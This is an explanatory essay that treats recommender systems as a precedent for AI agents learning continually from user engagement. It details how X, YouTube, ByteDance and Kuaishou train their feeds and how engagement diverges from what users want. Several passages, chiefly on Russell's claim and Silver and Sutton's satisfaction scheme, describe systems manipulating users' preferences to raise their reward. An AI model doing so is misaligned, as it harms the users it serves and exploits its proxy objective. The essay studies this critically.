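# Recommender systems as a precedent for AI agents that learn continually from user engagement

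## Why recommenders are compared with general AI agents

A recommender chooses which items from a large collection to show a user by predicting how the user will respond. Examples include the feeds of TikTok, Facebook and X and the home pages of YouTube and Netflix. Search engines and shopping sites fit the definition more loosely, because users first say what they want. People spend a lot of time with these systems. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon cite about a billion hours a day on Facebook in 2017 and more than a billion on YouTube in 2019, though recommenders did not choose everything people saw in those hours.

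AI safety researchers took an interest in recommenders as a precedent for general AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals on their own across many kinds of task. A recommender is rewarded based on human behaviour, and it keeps learning from that behaviour after its release. Some prominent researchers now propose to build general agents in a similar way. Companies have run recommenders this way for years on billions of people, and their record offers evidence of how such agents might turn out.

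### The parts of a video feed

A short-video feed picks one video from millions to show a user. She watches it to the end or swipes it away, and the feed picks another. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* describes the same cycle for software agents in general, in which the agent picks from its available actions, the user responds, and the agent picks again. The user's response reveals something about what she knows and likes, and it also determines how much the agent's choice was worth.

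A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A video recommender's policy uses a person's viewing history to choose the next video. The reward is the number that training pushes the policy to increase. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and training makes the ones that brought reward more likely. Many recommenders use a simpler method. They predict clicks or viewing time and show the item with the highest prediction, but the predicted quantity still serves as a reward.

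For a feed, the reward usually comes from engagement, which is measured user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Engagement is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that engineers train a system to increase in place of what its designers or users want. A server can record that someone watched videos for forty minutes, but not whether the time was well spent. Using engagement as the reward assumes that behaviour is a useful guide to what people want, need or value. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) states this assumption explicitly and calls it imperfect. A company can also collect satisfaction signals, meaning a user's stated or implied approval, such as a thumbs-up or a survey answer. These may be closer to what designers or users want, but they are still proxies.

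Continual learning means repeatedly updating a deployed system on data from its own use. For example, the feed that picks a user's video tonight has already learned from last night's swipes by that user and everyone else. A model that its developer trains once and then releases unchanged does not learn continually. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, finds the phrase "continual learning" redundant. "All learning is continual. It's not a special phase," he says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

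One more distinction carries much of the later argument. A myopic system optimizes only the immediate response and gives no credit for later effects. A long-horizon system optimizes the sum of responses over many interactions, so that later effects count. In the usual notation, with r₀ for the reward now, r₁ for the next one and so on, a long-horizon system maximizes the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

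where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1 that sets how much the future weighs. At γ = 0 only the first term survives, and the system is myopic.

In an invented example, a feed can show a user either a stand-alone football clip or the first part of a serial tonight. The clip doesn't change the user's habits, and it leads to six minutes of watch time tonight and on every later evening. The serial leads to only four minutes tonight, but the user comes back for it and watches for eight minutes on every later evening. A myopic feed, which counts only tonight's watch time, shows the clip. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the clip is worth 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 and the serial is worth 4 + (0.9 × 8) / (1 − 0.9) = 76, so a long-horizon feed shows the serial. The two are worth the same at γ = 0.5.

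That sum doesn't explain why the later evenings went better, because the feed would get the same eight minutes in either of two cases. Perhaps she would always have enjoyed the serial but hadn't heard of it. Or perhaps watching it gave her a new taste. The second case is a preference shift, which is a change in what a user wants rather than in what the system knows about the user.

### Agents that learn from streams of experience

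Long horizons and continual learning are central to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which Sutton wrote with David Silver, who played a leading part in the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind. Silver and Sutton argue that AI is close to exhausting what it can learn from human writing, because developers have used up, or soon will, most of the data that could improve a strong system. They argue that further progress has to come from data that agents produce by acting in the world and observing what happens.

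Silver and Sutton say such an agent would live in a "stream of experience". With today's chat models, typically little or nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. Silver and Sutton describe a health assistant that reads a user's wearable devices for months and adjusts its advice as trends develop, or a tutor that follows a language learner for years. The agent would take whatever steps serve its long-term goal, including some that bring no immediate benefit or even do harm in the short run. Recommending the serial in the feed, despite the poor first evening, is a step of that kind.

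Silver and Sutton also want to change where the reward comes from. Developers commonly train language models on ratings from people who judge an answer before anybody has acted on it. An agent that learns from these ratings cannot discover a strategy that the raters undervalue. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which are signals that come from an action's consequences. For example, a person who ate a cake would report whether it was tasty, instead of an expert giving an opinion of the recipe. Their list of possible signals includes exam results, error rates, health metrics and energy consumption. It also includes sales, visits and likes, which the operator of a video feed already counts.

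Silver and Sutton recognize that an agent that maximized one fixed signal would make a poor general assistant, so they sketch a scheme with two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns by trial and error to increase a reward, a single number that a separate neural network computes from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks for help with her fitness, the network might combine her heart rate, sleep and daily steps. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied she is, and training uses her reports to improve how the network selects and weighs the signals.

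Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation and describe it in words. Let R be the reward network, with adjustable settings φ, and let π(φ) be the policy the agent learns by maximising R under those settings. Let S(π) be the satisfaction users report under a policy π. The lower level finds π(φ), and the upper level searches for the φ that maximises S(π(φ)).

The scheme makes efficient use of scarce satisfaction reports by relying on plentiful heartbeat data. Silver and Sutton also present it as a safety feature. They argue that if the agent begins to pursue a signal to absurd lengths, users will show concern, and the upper level can correct the reward before much damage occurs. They add that nothing guarantees perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts alone for long periods. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputes that the scheme solves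 the problem.

Silver and Sutton write in a footnote to the essay that one may treat human feedback as the single reward that forms the agent's overall objective, with the network's rewards as a means to it. This brings the agent closer to a recommender than the main text does, because the whole agent then works to increase a measured human response, as a feed does. A feed could even take the same form, with a ranker that maximizes a weighted sum of watch time, likes and return visits, and a slower process that adjusts the weights until surveyed users report more satisfaction. Reported satisfaction would rise if the system served its users better, but also if the users became easier to satisfy, and the objective does not distinguish between the two.

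Investors have since funded the general programme. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, which is committed to reinforcement learning, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Sutton has founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed in the belief that AI should learn during operation rather than once from static datasets (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). Neither article connects these plans with user satisfaction, and Kahn mentions only a reward set by the person training the model. The two-level scheme is one proposed option, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that other approaches may work.

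### Russell's claim about clicks

Six years before that essay, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned about machines that learn from human responses in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His example was the social media feed. A question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes the passage at length.

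Russell argues that algorithms designed to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the feed presents, do so by changing what people like rather than simply learning it and showing them that: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." The more predictable a user is, the more reliably the feed can offer her something she will click.

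Suppose a user wants football videos on half her evenings and cookery videos on the other half, and the feed cannot predict which she will want. Whichever it shows first, she clicks half the time. If her tastes drift until she wants football nine evenings in ten, the feed can lead with football and get a click 90 per cent of the time. The whole increase comes from the change in her tastes, since the videos are no better than before.

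Russell then argues that people with more extreme political views are easier to predict, so an algorithm that raises its reward by modifying its environment, here the user's mind, will tend to push people toward the extremes. He holds this process responsible for a resurgence of fascism and possibly, in time, for the end of NATO and the European Union. He then asks the reader to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do, which connects news feeds to the book's subject, advanced AI. Russell objects to what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and leave it to find the means, and he uses the feed as an example of that design already going wrong.

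Russell (2023) repeated the claim slightly more cautiously in *Written Testimony*, submitted to a US Senate subcommittee. In his book, he had stated it as fact, but here he says that "theoretical analysis and simulations" suggest that recommenders learn to manipulate users. He rests the link between extremity and predictability on common sense. He also says that nobody can run the large-scale experiments that would test the hypothesis, and blames the companies' secrecy.

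The forum poster accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that existing ones do. Making a person more predictable is hard, and any gain from it might be lost in the noise or be trivial next to the gain from matching the tastes she already has. The poster also points out that a feed that introduces someone to a new channel gets more clicks from her afterwards without having changed what she wants. The page also mentions a Facebook experiment that used deep reinforcement learning to adjust notifications. This method allows some planning ahead, so it could in theory create an incentive to change preferences, though it was unclear whether a myopic method would have done as well. Field experiments have since tested parts of Russell's account.

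### Recommenders as practice

Vendrov and Nixon take a more hopeful view of the resemblance. They argue that people who work on aligning recommenders are also practising for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed human abilities in all areas. They use "aligning" a recommender to mean bringing it closer to what its users value, above all to what they would choose with more information and more time to deliberate.

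Vendrov and Nixon's case depends on technical problems that recommenders share with general AI agents. Both must withstand hostile manipulation, and intelligence agencies and search-engine marketers already attack recommenders constantly. Both must learn what people value from ordinary language and make good use of scarce high-quality feedback. Both should be able to explain their choices and ask users what they want. Recommenders have millions of users and produce results quickly, so researchers can find out which ideas fail far sooner than they could with systems that do not yet exist. Among other products, Vendrov and Nixon imagine a recommender that lets a user state a goal, such as getting physically fit, and adjusts its suggestions to support it. Silver and Sutton's fitness assistant is nearly the same product, with more freedom to act.

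Vendrov and Nixon guess that robustly aligning recommenders would solve between 1 and 10 per cent of the AGI problem, but they can imagine 0.1 or 90 per cent and have very little confidence in any of these figures. They also think the work could backfire. People who learn to trust aligned recommenders might hand more decisions to more powerful systems, on which the same techniques no longer work, and tools that reduce anger in a feed could also be used to increase it. The objection they take most seriously is that companies will align recommenders anyway once doing so is profitable, in which case outside effort adds little.

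Their essay originally also blamed recommenders for damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization. In October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for such harms was "quite weak and speculative", and that their main argument did not strongly depend on it. That seems right, because practice on recommenders is useful if general agents share their problems, whether or not feeds have hurt anyone. Russell's argument does depend on evidence of harm, because he presents the feed as a case where the failure has already happened.

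### Three questions in one claim

Russell's passage moves quickly from what feeds do to what they have learned to do. It contains three separate questions:

- Does the system influence its users, so that they would want or do something different if it had shown them something else?
- Does its training reward that influence?
- Has the system learned to seek it?

The answers to these questions can differ. Suppose the user of the video feed develops a taste for serials. The feed has influenced her, but a myopic feed could have done so by accident, by recommending a first episode only because it was the best video available that evening. Training rewards the change in her taste only if her later viewing counts in favour of that recommendation, either through a long-horizon objective or because engineers keep whichever version of the feed has the most loyal users. A feed whose training rewards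 the change may still never learn to cause it if the effect is small and takes months to appear.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) concludes that, without an agreed definition of manipulation and reliable tools to measure it, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people even when their designers did not intend it. This conclusion does not establish that such manipulation occurs.

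Each question also needs different evidence. An experiment that removes the ranked feed for a randomly chosen group of users can measure influence. Finding out what the training rewards requires knowing the objective and the learning algorithm, and outsiders seldom see either. To establish that a feed has learned to seek the change, a researcher would have to keep the reward for the serial's four minutes tonight, remove the reward for the gain on later evenings, retrain the feed, and check whether it still picks the serial.

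## How a deployed recommender learns from its users

Companies seldom disclose what they train a feed to do, but X has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, and engineers at ByteDance, YouTube and Kuaishou have written papers about their own systems. Together, these sources cover the whole cycle, from the first search for items to the tests a new version must pass before launch.

### From millions of posts to one feed

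X (2026) describes how its feed works in the documentation for a May 2026 code release. When a user opens the app, the system loads her recent engagement history and the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers recent posts from those accounts as candidates, and a search model finds more candidates among posts from the rest of the platform. The search model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same for every post. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and a high total means a close match. This calculation takes little computing, so the system can search a huge number of posts this way and leave slower processing for the few that remain.

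Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts she has blocked or muted. A larger model then makes predictions about the rest. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from the language model Grok-1. For each post, it predicts the probability that this user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking it, replying, sharing it, following its author or reporting it. X combines the predictions into one number:

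score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

Here P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of action i, and wᵢ is the weight X gives that action. Actions that X wants have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones. The system lowers scores for authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts scores for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. After a last check for spam and violence, it shows her the posts with the highest totals.

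Twitter (now X) had already published a formula of this kind in 2023, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted the high weight it gave to predicted negative feedback. The current system differs mainly in how it makes the predictions. The version X published in January 2026 relies on the transformer instead of hand-designed features, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. That release left out the weights (heise online, *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*). X added them in August 2026, in a release 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one, but it still withholds the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, citing TechCrunch for both details).

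The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists some of the August weights. A like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5, and copying the post's link 20. Suppose one post is a joke and another is a guide to repairing bicycles. The user is more likely to like or reply to the joke, and more likely to copy the link to the guide.

| Predicted action | Weight | Joke: probability | Joke: points | Guide: probability | Guide: points |
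|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 0.4% | 0.020 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.6% | 0.120 |
| Score | | | 0.120 | | 0.160 |

The guide comes first. If X cut the weight for copying a link from 20 to 5, the joke would come first instead, scoring 0.105 to the guide's 0.070. The two would tie at a weight of 12. The order would change only because the company valued one kind of behaviour differently, since the posts and the user's predicted behaviour would be the same.

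Negative weights can matter even more. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* lists a weight of −234 for a predicted report. The outlet may have confused weights with multiples of a like's weight, since it lists 8 for a follow where The Space Lab lists 4. But even if the weight is half as large, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report would lower a post's score by 0.117, which is nearly the joke's entire score.

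All 15 predictions in the May release concern what the user will do with the post in front of her, not whether she will open the app tomorrow. A follow brings her more posts by the same author later, but the score counts only the follow itself. This makes the ranker close to myopic, and X is not unusual in this respect. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes existing recommenders as models that predict the immediate reward from one item or a list of items.

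### From a click to an updated model

Once the feed has shown its posts, the user's responses become training data. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes how this works in a system that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built and uses in a recommendation product for other businesses. One stream of data records what users do, and another records the information the system had about the user and the item when it made the recommendation. A program matches records from the two streams by each request's key to produce training examples such as "a user with this history received this video and liked it". Some responses come late, as when a shopper buys something days after first seeing it, so the program keeps unmatched records on disk until their matches arrive.

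In batch training, engineers store examples and train on them later. ByteDance's Monolith also trains on each example as it arrives, and continues to do so after launch. Updating the copy of the model that serves users is difficult because the models take up several terabytes and must keep working during an update. Most of a model consists of embeddings for individual users and items, and only a few of these change in any minute, so Monolith sends the changed embeddings to the serving copy every few minutes. It sends the rest of the network, which changes slowly and applies to everybody, once a day.

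To test whether faster updates improve predictions, Liu and colleagues replayed a week of public data on advertising clicks, training a model on the first five days and letting it keep learning through the last two. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. AUC was about 79.4 per cent with no updates to the serving model, 79.66 per cent with updates every five hours and 79.80 per cent with updates every half hour. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by 14 to 18 per cent over batch training on each of seven days. This gain is far larger than the replay would suggest, and it may not carry over to a video feed because it comes from adverts. Both tests measure only how well a model predicts clicks.

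A feed can also adapt without any training. X's ranker takes the user's recent history as an input, so a new like can change the next predictions while the model's parameters stay the same. Retraining also applies what the model learns from one user's behaviour to other users.

### Looking a few hours ahead at YouTube

A model that learns every minute may still predict only the next click. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender that also accounts for later rewards. For a user in state s, which summarizes her history, the system's policy π(a|s) gives the probability of recommending each video a. The reward for a recommended video is zero if she ignores it and otherwise depends on what she does with it after clicking. The system credits each recommendation with R, the discounted sum of rewards over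 the next 4 to 10 hours.

The learning rule is REINFORCE, an old and simple method in reinforcement learning. After each recommendation, it adjusts the policy's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + η × R × ∇ log π(a|s)

The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make that recommendation more likely, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Recommendations that led to more reward therefore get a larger update. In the serial example, recommending the first part would get credit for the user watching the second part that night, but not for the longer viewing on later evenings, which is beyond the horizon.

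REINFORCE assumes on-policy data, meaning training data produced by the same version of the system that is learning. YouTube didn't have such data, because it collected logs every few hours and updated the policy many times between launches, and the logs also included the choices of other recommenders. Without a correction, the system learns to favour a video simply because older systems showed it often. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation with ten items whose rewards ran from 1 to 10. The old policy favoured items with low rewards, showing the worst one 10 times in 55 and the best one once in 55. Without a correction, the new policy learned to choose each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy had shown it. This gives the two middle items a probability of 13.6 per cent each and the best item 4.5 per cent, the same as the worst.

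The off-policy correction multiplies each step by a ratio:

θ ← θ + η × [π(a|s) / β(a|s)] × R × ∇ log π(a|s)

where β(a|s) is the probability that the older systems would have recommended the video. Suppose they would have shown it to 1 per cent of such users and the new policy would show it to 10 per cent. Each recorded showing then counts ten times, to make up for the showings that are missing from the log. If the older systems would have shown it to 50 per cent, each showing counts only a fifth. With this correction, the simulated policy found the best item.

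YouTube's engineers had to estimate β because they didn't control many of the recommenders in the log. They trained a second output of the network to predict what the mixture of older systems would choose. They also capped the ratio at about 20, because otherwise one lucky click on a rarely shown video could dominate training. When they raised the cap to about 148 in a live test, watch time fell by 0.52 per cent. The ratio is still an approximation, because it corrects for the current recommendation but not for how the policies would differ afterwards. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the method by multiplying the ratios over several steps of a session.

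YouTube's page shows several videos at once, which calls for another adjustment. If the system draws K videos, it multiplies each step by

K × (1 − π(a|s))ᴷ⁻¹

With K = 16, the value YouTube used, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video the policy almost never picks and about 0.56 for one it picks a fifth of the time. Training therefore raises a good video's probability quickly until the video is likely to appear somewhere on the page, then more slowly, which leaves room for other videos.

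This last change increased watch time by 0.85 per cent in a live test. The basic correction had no significant effect on watch time, but it nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most frequently suggested videos. Users also viewed 0.53 per cent more videos, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of greater enjoyment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that YouTube tested each improvement against a system that already included the previous one, so the gains cannot be added together.

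The policy was only one of YouTube's many sources of candidate videos, and a separate model ranked all the candidates before the user saw any. A video that the policy favoured for its later effects still had to rank well.

### Learning to bring users back at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, extended the horizon from hours to many visits. Its aim was retention, the share of users who come back, usually measured on the next day. A user's return depends on everything she saw during a visit and on much else, so it can't be credited to any one video. Cai and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to set the weights in the score, and left the usual formula to rank the videos. At every request, their system, RLUR, sets eight weights for that user, covering predictions such as watch time, likes, follows and comments. The app then shows her the six videos with the highest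 weighted totals. RLUR can give a like a different weight at each request, whereas the weight in X's published configuration is fixed.

If T₁ is the time between the end of this visit and the start of the next, T₂ the gap after that, and so on, RLUR tries to minimize

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

A discount factor of γ = 0.95 worked best. At that value, the fifteenth gap still counts about half as much as the first, so the objective is long-horizon. But return times are a poor training signal, because they arrive hours or days late and vary with weekends and the news. Heavy users also come back quickly whatever they see. Kuaishou's engineers therefore compared each return time with a prediction, trained separate policies for heavy and light users, and added watch time and interactions to the reward.

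Cai and colleagues tested the value of looking ahead in a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs. Simulated users returned after 2.001 days on average with a basic version of RLUR optimized only for the next return, 1.961 days with a version that also counted later returns (γ = 0.9), and 1.892 days with the full system. In the live app, the researchers randomly divided users between RLUR and an automatic search for good weights. After 100 days, users given RLUR opened the app 0.45 per cent more often, and their next-day retention was 0.053 per cent higher. These effects are small, but the researchers say that at this scale even a 0.01 per cent change in retention is statistically significant. The results show that a company can train a feed on whether people return, but they don't explain why people returned.

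Kuaishou has since begun to replace the pipeline around those weights. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) presents a single model that generates recommendations directly, in place of separate stages for finding and ranking candidates. In mid-2025, it handled a quarter of requests on Kuaishou's main app and its Lite version, and increased the time people spent on them by 0.54 and 1.24 per cent respectively. It also cost about a tenth as much to run as the old pipeline. Like chatbots, it is trained with a reward model. According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), the reward model compares possible lists of videos, and training makes the better lists more likely. Kuaishou's shopping service works in a similar way. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, serving more than 400 million people a day, in which the ranking model provides the reward for training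 the model that retrieves products.

Using more reinforcement learning does not necessarily make a recommender optimize for longer-term outcomes. If the reward model predicts only immediate clicks or purchases, a policy trained on its predictions will optimize only for those.

### A/B tests as an outer loop

Before launching a new version of a recommender, a company usually runs an A/B test. It randomly assigns some users to the new version, leaves the rest with the old one, and compares the results. These tests form a slower outer loop around training, in which the company keeps the versions that score best.

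*Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a platform where engineers adjusted the weights in the score by hand over several rounds and used online experiments to choose which weights to keep. The platform's outcomes of interest include retained users, which no prediction about a single item captures. The automatic search that Kuaishou used as its baseline does much the same without the engineers. It tries many sets of weights, keeps the best, and searches near them for better ones.

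This loop can make a myopic ranker behave as if it planned ahead. Suppose the makers of the football clips and the serial post on a feed with X's formula, and users tend to follow an account after watching the first part of a serial. Engineers test a version that doubles the weight on follows, which makes it show more serials. Its users watch less than the others on the first evening, but a month later 62 per cent of them still use the app, compared with 60 per cent of the others, so the company launches the new version. The ranker is still trained to predict only immediate responses. Serials spread because the company chose the version that kept more users, and it would have chosen that version even if the serials had changed what those users wanted.

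Selecting versions by A/B test is cruder than training. RLUR can set new weights for each user at each request, whereas an A/B test compares a few versions and needs many users for each. The outer loop can't produce an elaborate strategy for retaining one particular user unless some version already contains it. During the test, the new version also learns mostly from its predecessor's choices. YouTube gave its test versions to a small portion of users, so nearly all their training data came from the version they were meant to replace.

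The outer loop's time horizon depends on what the company measures and for how long. YouTube's comparison of different values of K lasted five days. At Kuaishou, the advantage in retention grew slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply until day 100, so a five-day test would have missed most of it.

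## Where engagement departs from what users want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question the assumption that what people do shows what they want, which economists call revealed preference. In their example, a party guest eats a whole bowl of crisps while wishing that somebody would take it away, and a host who sees only the empty bowl will refill it. Like the host, the platform in their model tries to make people happy. It has no interest in profit, but because it sees only its users' behaviour, it can still misjudge what they want.

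The user's tastes stay the same throughout, so the problem arises without any preference shift.

### Two selves and one viewing history

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and cares how the evening goes, while the impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self chooses whether to stay or leave. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, though someone who thinks an evening of silly videos needs no justification could disagree.

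Every item also takes time that the user could spend elsewhere. Suppose this time is worth 1 per item. If the user continues after each item with probability c, they watch 1/(1 − c) items on average.

| | Feed X | Feed Y |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each item | 3 | 0.5 |
| Chance of continuing | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average items watched | 2 | 10 |
| Net gain per item | 2 | −0.5 |
| Net gain per session | 4 | −5 |

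A company that compares the feeds by engagement picks Y because users watch five times as much of it, even though they would have been better off never opening it.

In the full model, the reflective self knows what a visit is worth on average and stays away from a feed that would leave the user worse off, so Y would get no visits. Y beats X only with people who end up on it anyway, perhaps because a friend has sent them a video from it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that such embedded videos bypass the reflective self's first decision, whether to visit.

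A feed can also use up nearly all of a visit's benefit without driving the user away. The full model divides a session into two phases. In the first, the reflective self still wants to watch, and after each item it wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the impulsive self keeps the user watching with probability p after each one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". If each item is worth v in the first phase and the user's time is worth W per item, then on average

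items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Feed X has v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5. Suppose its engineers make it steadily more moreish and change nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

The engineers can see that sessions have tripled in length, but not that the user no longer gains anything from them. If they raise p any further, a visit leaves her worse off than staying away, so she stops coming and engagement drops from six items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

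Longer sessions can be good for the user too. If the engineers had left p at zero and made the feed interesting for longer, with q = 5/6, the user would also have watched six items, for a net gain of 12. Session length is the same in both cases, so the engineers can't use it to tell which kind of feed they have built.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available one, it must either be more moreish or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item. The second case can arise even if the user never acts on impulse. If the items on Feed Y were worth 1.2 instead of 0.5, a purely reflective user could watch ten of them for a net gain of 2, when two items on Feed X would have gained her 4. For example, someone who only wants to fix a tap watches for longer and gains less when a repair tutorial is stretched over ten videos.

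### How much use people would rather avoid

One way to measure how strong the impulsive self is in real users is to let people set time limits in advance, which gives the decision back to the reflective self. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, did this in a randomized experiment with about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. Participants installed an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

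A randomly chosen 60 per cent of participants could set their own daily limit for each app, and any change took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78 per cent set limits strict enough to matter and were still using them in the final weeks. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. Paying to restrict yourself makes little sense unless you expect to act against your own plans.

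In a separate random draw, a quarter of the participants were offered $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 fewer minutes a day during those weeks, 19 fewer in the next three weeks, and 12 fewer in the three after that. Because the payments had ended, the researchers attribute the later reductions to habit, meaning that using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow.

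From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that people without self-control problems would use the apps 48 minutes a day less, a reduction of 31 per cent. Of the 48 minutes, the 22 from the limits are a conservative estimate of the use that people don't want at any given moment. The other 26 come from habit, because giving in today makes tomorrow's temptation stronger.

Neither figure measures the effect of ranking, because a person can struggle to put down a phone that shows her friends' messages in the order they arrived, and a web browser is not a recommender. The surveys also guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, and the researchers think that offering the feature without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. But the estimated effect of self-control problems grew when they reweighted the sample to resemble the American population.

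Individuals also vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A recommender that learns from watch time gives all these minutes the same weight, so the people who most want to stop supply a disproportionate share of the behaviour it learns from. The brief also notes that short-video feeds have spread widely since 2020, which may have changed these numbers.

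### What Twitter users said about their timelines

An experiment on time limits shows that people use apps more than they would like, but it can't show which posts they would rather have missed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users about individual tweets. In February 2023, 806 people installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's ranker had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then judged both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order.

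The second set of tweets matters because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking, so comparing the two timelines gives a better idea of what the ranker adds to that person's own choices. In the table, positive numbers mean the ranked timeline scored higher. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers varied within the chronological timeline.

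| Difference from the chronological timeline | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Overall, Twitter users slightly preferred the ranker's choices, but they liked the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen without it. Those tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers with a worse opinion of those opponents. Twitter's A/B tests had found that the ranked timeline keeps people on the platform longer. A company that looked only at those tests would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the political tweets.

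The researchers expected the ranked timeline to leave people happier and less angry. A/B tests favour rankers that bring users back, and the researchers assumed that pleasant feelings would do this. But readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, which were all four emotions in the survey.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets in the same set that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. People who get what they say they want may therefore hear less from those who disagree with them. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided this problem and still cut hostility sharply.

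The audit studied the ranker at one point in time, and X has since replaced that ranker. The participants were younger than Twitter users generally and more likely to be Democrats. They judged twenty tweets one after another, which is unlike scrolling past most of them. The ranker also influences the chronological timeline, since people often follow accounts that it has shown them.

### Facebook's 30-point comment

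Facebook had already tried to replace one kind of engagement with a better one. In January 2018, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product teams to aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content (Fortune, 2018). He cited research that watching passively did less for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a second motive, found in internal documents. Likes, comments and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave.

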